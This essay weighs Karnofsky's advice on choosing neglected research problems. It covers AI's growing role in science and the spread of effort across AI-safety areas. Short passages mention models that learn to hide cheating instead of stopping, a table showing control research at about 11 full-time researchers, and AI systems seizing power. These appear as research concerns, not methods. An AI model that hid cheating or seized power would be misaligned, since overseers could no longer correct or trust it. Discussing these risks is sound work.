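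Graham's examples are weaker evidence. They are essays, the programming language Lisp and venture funding, all fields in which he made his name, as he hints himself. We don't hear from people who tried a new approach in an apparently exhausted field and found that it really was exhausted. His advice also conflicts with Chu and Evans's finding that new papers in large fields struggle to get noticed. But elite prizewinners in the chemistry study were unusually likely to find new links within an established cluster of chemicals, and Foster and colleagues suggest that such links attract attention because a community already cares about the subject.

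Michael Nielsen's example of Turing suggests another option, founding a new field. Karnofsky replied that major new fields are getting scarcer too, since people can discover modern physics or modern biology only once. This is a reasonable defence of his account of stagnation, but it is awkward for his career advice. He tells ambitious people to avoid areas where others have already made the easy finds, and by his own argument founding fields is one of those areas, with odds worsening much as they are in established fields such as physics.

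Karnofsky's count of major sciences may be too pessimistic, because it includes genetics and neuroscience under biology and leaves out economics. It would also leave out Tetlock's forecasting research. People can do very well without founding a field as large as computer science.

It is also unclear that anyone can set out to do what Turing did. In 1928 David Hilbert, one of the most famous mathematicians alive, helped to publicise the question of whether a mechanical procedure could decide if any given statement of logic is valid. Turing answered it in a 1936 paper, at about the same time as Alonzo Church. He invented his imaginary computing machines to settle this problem, and they turned out to matter more than the answer. He might not have invented them if he had gone looking for a question that nobody was asking.

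### What AI changes

In *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, Karnofsky wrote that advanced AI "could cause an explosion in innovation", and that without something like it we are probably headed for stagnation eventually. In 2026 AI began to produce major results in some of the most heavily worked areas of mathematics. In November, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. 黄 (2026) reported in *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点* that OpenAI had released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model in October, some with computer-checkable proofs.

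These results show that old, crowded fields still contained great discoveries, but they don't make such fields a better choice for an ambitious newcomer. Famous open problems in mathematics suit AI unusually well because they have precise statements and a computer can check a formal proof. Anyone who works on them now competes with AI systems that can produce hundreds of papers, and Karnofsky's point about crowding applies to AI competitors as well as human ones.

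A neglected question might not offer much protection from competition either. Human researchers take years to retrain, but a company can redirect its AI agents in an afternoon, so a field could go from empty to crowded within weeks of somebody stating a promising question. That would leave less room for people who are good at answering questions and make the ability to choose them more important.

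People seem to have an advantage in choosing questions for now, but it is uncertain whether they will keep it. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its staff's regular tasks, which include planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

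Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested the choice of questions more directly. They compared models' proposals with the published work of Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist, and judged the questions separately from the study designs. According to 杨 (2026), in *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beat Snyder on design 93% of the time, but no OpenAI model reached 50% on choice of question. Only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was clearly better than Snyder at both. A model that loses to Snyder may still choose better questions than most political scientists.

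Models have also struggled to come up with new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked them to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises a larger experiment, in which AI agents wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks. The agents reliably checked results by running code, but had few new ideas.

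AI may even be making research more uniform. James Evans, a sociologist and co-author of the chemistry study, reports in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026) that the range of ideas in 39 million papers narrowed after ChatGPT's release. The timing doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused this. But Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that scientists exploring research directions often ask ChatGPT what to investigate, although they usually supply the idea themselves when developing a specific question. If many people take suggestions from a few similar models, they will probably overlook the same things, and someone who looks elsewhere will have less competition. Other scientists may be less receptive to that person's ideas, though, because when 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas for Evans's study, they preferred those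 that resembled their own.

This opening may not last long. AI research agents also tend to crowd onto the same projects, but Fantl (2026) says in *Dear autonomous researcher* that a few instructions are enough to spread them out. Hall and Myers mention other analyses in which AI's ability to direct its own experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. In their own test, models were poor at designing studies for almost two years, then improved abruptly in January 2026. If models improve at choosing questions in the same way, a student who starts a doctorate now, counting on being better at it than AI, could lose that advantage before finishing.

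## What does the argument imply for choosing problems in AI safety?

Karnofsky suggests that the next Nick Bostrom may work on AI alignment instead of hunting for crucial considerations. His reason is that nearly all of Bostrom's insights, such as his arguments for reducing the risk of human extinction, came more than ten years before the post, when effective altruism had no name and hardly anybody was thinking about such topics. Karnofsky believes that nobody, including Bostrom, has found a comparable insight since.

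Karnofsky's suggestion for the next Bostrom differs from his advice to would-be Einsteins. He steers them away from physics partly because it already has so many physicists. Few people have ever looked for crucial considerations, but the easy ones seem to him to be gone. The question he suggests instead, alignment, isn't new, since Bostrom himself helped make it famous. A question can be neglected even if everyone in a movement has heard of it, as long as few of them work on it.

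### A known problem with few people on it

Thirteen days later, Karnofsky (2022) turned this suggestion into a list of questions to work on, in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*. He thought that a few broad questions were holding up efforts to make the arrival of powerful AI go well, and that good answers would let funders use far more money and talent. He estimated that fewer than 20 people were working on such questions full-time. That figure covers AI strategy, not alignment research as a whole, and leaves out people working on their own.

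Karnofsky asked how hard we should expect alignment to be. If there are good arguments that it is very hard, funders could spend heavily on spreading those arguments and getting AI developers to coordinate. If there are good arguments that it isn't, they might do nearly the opposite and help the most responsible countries or companies move faster. He also asked what alignment result would deserve a $1 billion prize, and what a realistic best case for the transition to advanced AI would look like. He thought the leading AI companies had very little to say about that best case.

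Karnofsky claimed that a talented and dedicated generalist with no background in AI could, within a year, know enough to rank among the 25 most broadly knowledgeable people on alignment at the time he was writing. He meant someone who understands many lines of research and the arguments for each, not the best researcher in any of them. One commenter thought a year was much too short, because useful alignment research requires understanding how people make AI systems more capable. Even if the commenter was right, probably nobody would make Karnofsky's claim about physics.

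Aaron Scher drew a related lesson in March 2022 in Karnofsky's comment thread for *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*. Scher argued that if ideas get harder to find as a field matures, people may not need Newton's mathematical skill or Beethoven's creativity to make progress on a new problem, and that AI safety seemed a key example. His version applies to far more people than the argument in *To Match the Greats*, because few readers are potential Einsteins. It should also stop applying sooner, because a field that many people can contribute to will become crowded faster.

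### The case against looking for Cause X

Effective altruists use "Cause X" to mean a hypothetical cause, not yet recognised, that matters more than any they now prioritise. Karnofsky thought many of them wanted their most creative people to look for it, and he gave several reasons to prefer his own list.

His historical argument expands on the Bostrom passage. Newcomers to effective altruism often discover global poverty, then animal welfare, then extinction risk, and each feels like a revolution, so they expect more. But other people had worked out all these ideas very early. Bostrom published *Astronomical Waste*, a paper on the enormous value of humanity's long-term future, in 2003, eight years before the movement had a name. Karnofsky adds that the people who found these ideas were still around to find more.

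In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, says he thinks very few people now try to work out which new areas deserve attention. If he is right, and this was also true in the 2010s, a decade without discoveries is only modest evidence that little is left to discover, because few people were looking.

Karnofsky also argues that advanced AI would affect how well we could deal with nearly any other problem. Even if electrons could suffer, and preventing this were the most important thing anyone could do, a good way to start would still be to avoid a world run by misaligned AI and build a wiser civilisation that could tackle the problem properly. He compares this to being in mortal danger, when escaping is probably the right goal whatever one might later learn about life. The argument works well for problems that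 can wait, but not for those that people could settle irreversibly while introducing advanced AI, such as who controls it.

He had made a similar case in 2021, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, where he called the search for Cause X a bit overrated. He compared it to drawing causes from an urn. If the first few draws offer a chance to help a tenth of the world's population, it may be worth drawing again. Drawing again is worth less after finding a cause that could decide what kind of civilisation spreads across the galaxy. But he admitted that this cause was hard to make progress on, and the urn comparison accounts only for a cause's size. A somewhat smaller cause could be a better choice if people knew what to do about it.

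Karnofsky didn't think the search for new crucial considerations was worthless. In 2022 he concluded only that at least some of his questions had higher expected value and were about as challenging and neglected. He also thought work on those questions might turn up new crucial considerations anyway.

### Testing whether one can do the work

Karnofsky thought that the vast majority of people weren't suited to these questions, but that finding out was fairly cheap. He proposed a test in stages:

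1. Read a question and picture a full day spent on it. Stop if you have no idea what you would do.
2. Read enough background to start thinking and writing about it, without trying to master the literature.
3. Free up a day and see whether you manage at least two hours of focused work.
4. Free up four weeks and see whether you manage about 60 hours, or three hours per working day.
5. Spend several months on a rough draft that argues for one useful point, then get feedback.

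Karnofsky expected most people to stop somewhere in the first three stages, none of which requires leaving a job. This makes trying a neglected question much less risky. However, the first four stages mostly test whether someone can keep going. A person can spend 60 satisfying hours on a bad idea and might not learn that it's bad until other people read the draft.

In *The Wicked Problem Experience*, published the following week, Karnofsky described his own experience of such work as "a bit of a mental health gauntlet". For example, in GiveWell's first year he wanted to claim that its top charities had better evidence than the charities that hadn't applied, so he set out to check 48 websites, which he expected to take eight hours. Two weeks later he was a third of the way through, having been sidetracked by papers about wells, iron supplements and community health workers. He had no mentor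 or reviewer to tell him that rewording a sentence might have made the search unnecessary. He thought the resulting website was pretty bad, but still considered it a step towards the version that attracted serious money a few years later.

So it isn't surprising that more people admired the research questions than worked on them. Caleb Parikh of the Centre for Effective Altruism commented under Karnofsky's list that he had seen many people support others' attempts but had met few who put in substantial effort themselves.

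The 2021 interview suggests another reason for caution. Karnofsky advised people early in their careers to build an aptitude, such as managing projects or communicating ideas, instead of aiming for a particular job in a particular cause. He thought differences in how good people are at their work usually matter at least as much as anything they can predict about which cause or path is best. On this view, someone who would excel at something else shouldn't struggle at AI strategy just because few people work on it. That fits the evidence that researchers' work tends to have less impact when they move far from what they know.

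### Where people are scarce now

Karnofsky's view of AI safety had changed a lot by July 2025, when he recorded 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He recalled that around 2016 people could theorise about alignment or raise awareness of it, but had little way of telling whether either was working. Now he could list 39 well-defined projects. For example, researchers deliberately train AI models to misbehave, then test which remedies work. He had once expected little from alignment research, but now wanted to "shovel people into it". By then he had a large financial stake in Anthropic. He also said his list covered only work he happened to know about.

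Many of these projects come with a boss, a supportive organisation and a clear measure of success. AI safety is therefore coming to resemble the established fields that, according to *To Match the Greats*, won't produce legendary breakthroughs. The two pieces of advice are compatible if they are for different people. Someone who wants to reduce the risks from AI can do a lot of good on a well-defined project without making a legendary breakthrough.

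The field has also grown. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Adding up the estimates for individual organisations shows how unevenly the technical researchers are spread:

| Area | What researchers do | Full-time equivalents, 2025 |
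|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside AI models | 122 |
| Evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour | 100 |
| Control | Limit the harm a model could do even if it is misaligned | 11 |
| Agent foundations | Develop theories of how goal-directed systems reason and act | 8 |

These figures are rough because McAleese guessed staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and put each organisation in a single area. All 40 people counted at Anthropic are therefore under interpretability, while the control figure leaves out the large AI companies. Commenters also thought the counts for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were too low.

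Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that more than 500 people work "in some sense" on iterative alignment alone, meaning adjusting a model's behaviour through further training. That is nearly McAleese's total for the whole technical field. The two counts probably differ in whether they include the teams that train commercial models to behave well. Even so, Arb Research estimated that safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at each of the five large AI companies it compared.

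AI safety has continued to grow in 2026. By one count, which used an AI model to classify titles and abstracts, safety papers rose from 0.3% of those accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. By another estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical fellowships in AI safety this year, over three times the number of technical researchers McAleese counted in 2025. Few experienced people are available to supervise them. The field as a whole still looks small next to the AI industry, but a beginner who wants to do interpretability research now has plenty of competition. The field is now neglected mostly in particular areas.

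### The hard core of alignment

The most popular areas may also be the wrong ones. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in July 2022 that most alignment plans don't address the hard part of the problem. He expected AI systems' abilities to carry over to new situations much better than their good behaviour would, so methods that seem to work on weak systems would fail on strong ones. If he was right, hundreds of people could be working on alignment while its central difficulty remains neglected.

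Karnofsky had made a milder version of this point a few months earlier. He thought very little research was both likely to matter for the hardest parts of alignment and reasonably easy for newcomers to join. Arb Research's review gives some reason to think this is still a problem. It says iterative alignment assumes, among other things, that models would find it hard to deceive people without practice, and that training a model to do what we want also stops it doing what we don't want. The review mostly captures work on problems that researchers already know how to write papers about, so its headcounts don't show how many people are thinking about other problems.

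Karnofsky gives a partial answer in the 2025 interview. He accepts that training a model not to cheat might only teach it to hide its cheating, but he thinks current models are unreliable enough for researchers to check whether this has happened and to put some limits on how much they could be missing. This reassurance gets weaker as models improve, which is what worries Soares.

An area can be neglected because able people worked on it for years and then left. Agent foundations, the area most closely associated with the hard core, is tiny partly because MIRI, which did much to establish it, gave up most of its technical research. McAleese lists MIRI's ten-person technical effort as ending in 2024 and the institute's new work as advocacy. MIRI's leaders had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. This history is a reason for newcomers to expect slow progress,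 but it doesn't show that the questions are unimportant, since MIRI's main worry was time.

### Neglected causes beyond alignment

MacAskill thinks that effective altruism is "intellectually adrift" and should make the transition to a world with human-level AI one of its main missions. The areas he wants it to work on include the welfare and rights of AI systems, AI-driven persuasion, coups carried out with AI, and the governance of space. He believes that additional people would generally do more good in these areas than in technical safety. Technical researchers can already get exciting, high-status jobs that pay around $1 million a year including equity, whereas many of the other areas have almost no pipeline of new people.

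Almost everything MacAskill wants to add concerns advanced AI, so he isn't asking people to look for Cause X in the sense that Karnofsky resisted. They disagree more about how much effort should go into deciding what to work on. MacAskill's case also depends on how likely AI systems are to seize power. If that is very likely, preventing it matters far more than everything else on his list. He acknowledges this, but says that several people who worry more than he does about AI takeover also want more work on the other areas.

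He also doesn't want everybody to move into these areas at once. They have few organisations or fellowships to join, which reminds him of work on AI takeover in about 2014. He expects a few people to do the early research and build institutions while most others follow different careers and stay ready to switch later. This is close to Karnofsky's advice to build an aptitude first.

80,000 Hours has moved in the same direction. In September 2026, its *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* listed six "emerging priorities", including the moral status of digital minds, space governance and gradual disempowerment (the possibility that humans slowly lose influence as AI takes over their roles). 80,000 Hours thinks digital minds could be as important as its top problems, though it is very uncertain and the field isn't well developed. If Karnofsky is right about early arrivals, these are good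 places to look for ways to contribute a lot, though some will probably turn out to matter less than they now seem to.

### Has anyone found a new crucial consideration?

Gradual disempowerment is a good test of Karnofsky's claim that the discoveries have stopped. In a January 2025 paper, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that even if every AI system does what its owner wants, companies and governments might gradually stop needing human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and so lose their reasons to look after people's interests. This is arguably a new consideration because it implies that solving alignment wouldn't be enough. Somebody who accepts it might leave machine learning to work on economics or political institutions.

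The argument by Kulveit and colleagues is arguably a refinement, because people had worried about similar things for years. A commenter on Karnofsky's research questions suggested asking how good the future would be if AI were aligned, and listed existing work on how competition could spoil it, including a 2012 piece by Carl Shulman and a 2021 piece by Andrew Critch. Kulveit and colleagues developed the idea much further, but anyone who accepts it will still be trying to make the arrival of advanced AI go well.

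Another candidate is the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power. The argument for novelty is stronger here, because progress on alignment could make things worse by giving a would-be dictator AI systems that reliably obey their owner. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) suggested that this area was so neglected that working on it might be even more important than working on AI takeover, though it might seem less pressing once more people had studied it. By September 2026, 80,000 Hours was listing extreme power concentration as a core problem. But the basic fear isn't new either, as Karnofsky recalls already thinking in 2016 that a psychopath might take over the world.

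Neither the power-grab argument nor gradual disempowerment meets Karnofsky's standard of changing one's goals entirely, at least for people who already focus on AI. But if an earlier mention is enough to disqualify an idea, most of Bostrom's work on AI risk fails too, since the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about the need to keep an ultraintelligent machine under control. A fairer standard is whether an argument changes what many people work on. By that standard, the power-grab argument is probably a counterexample to Karnofsky's claim, and it is too early to tell whether gradual disempowerment is one. Both ideas came from people already studying advanced AI, which is where Karnofsky said new considerations might turn up.
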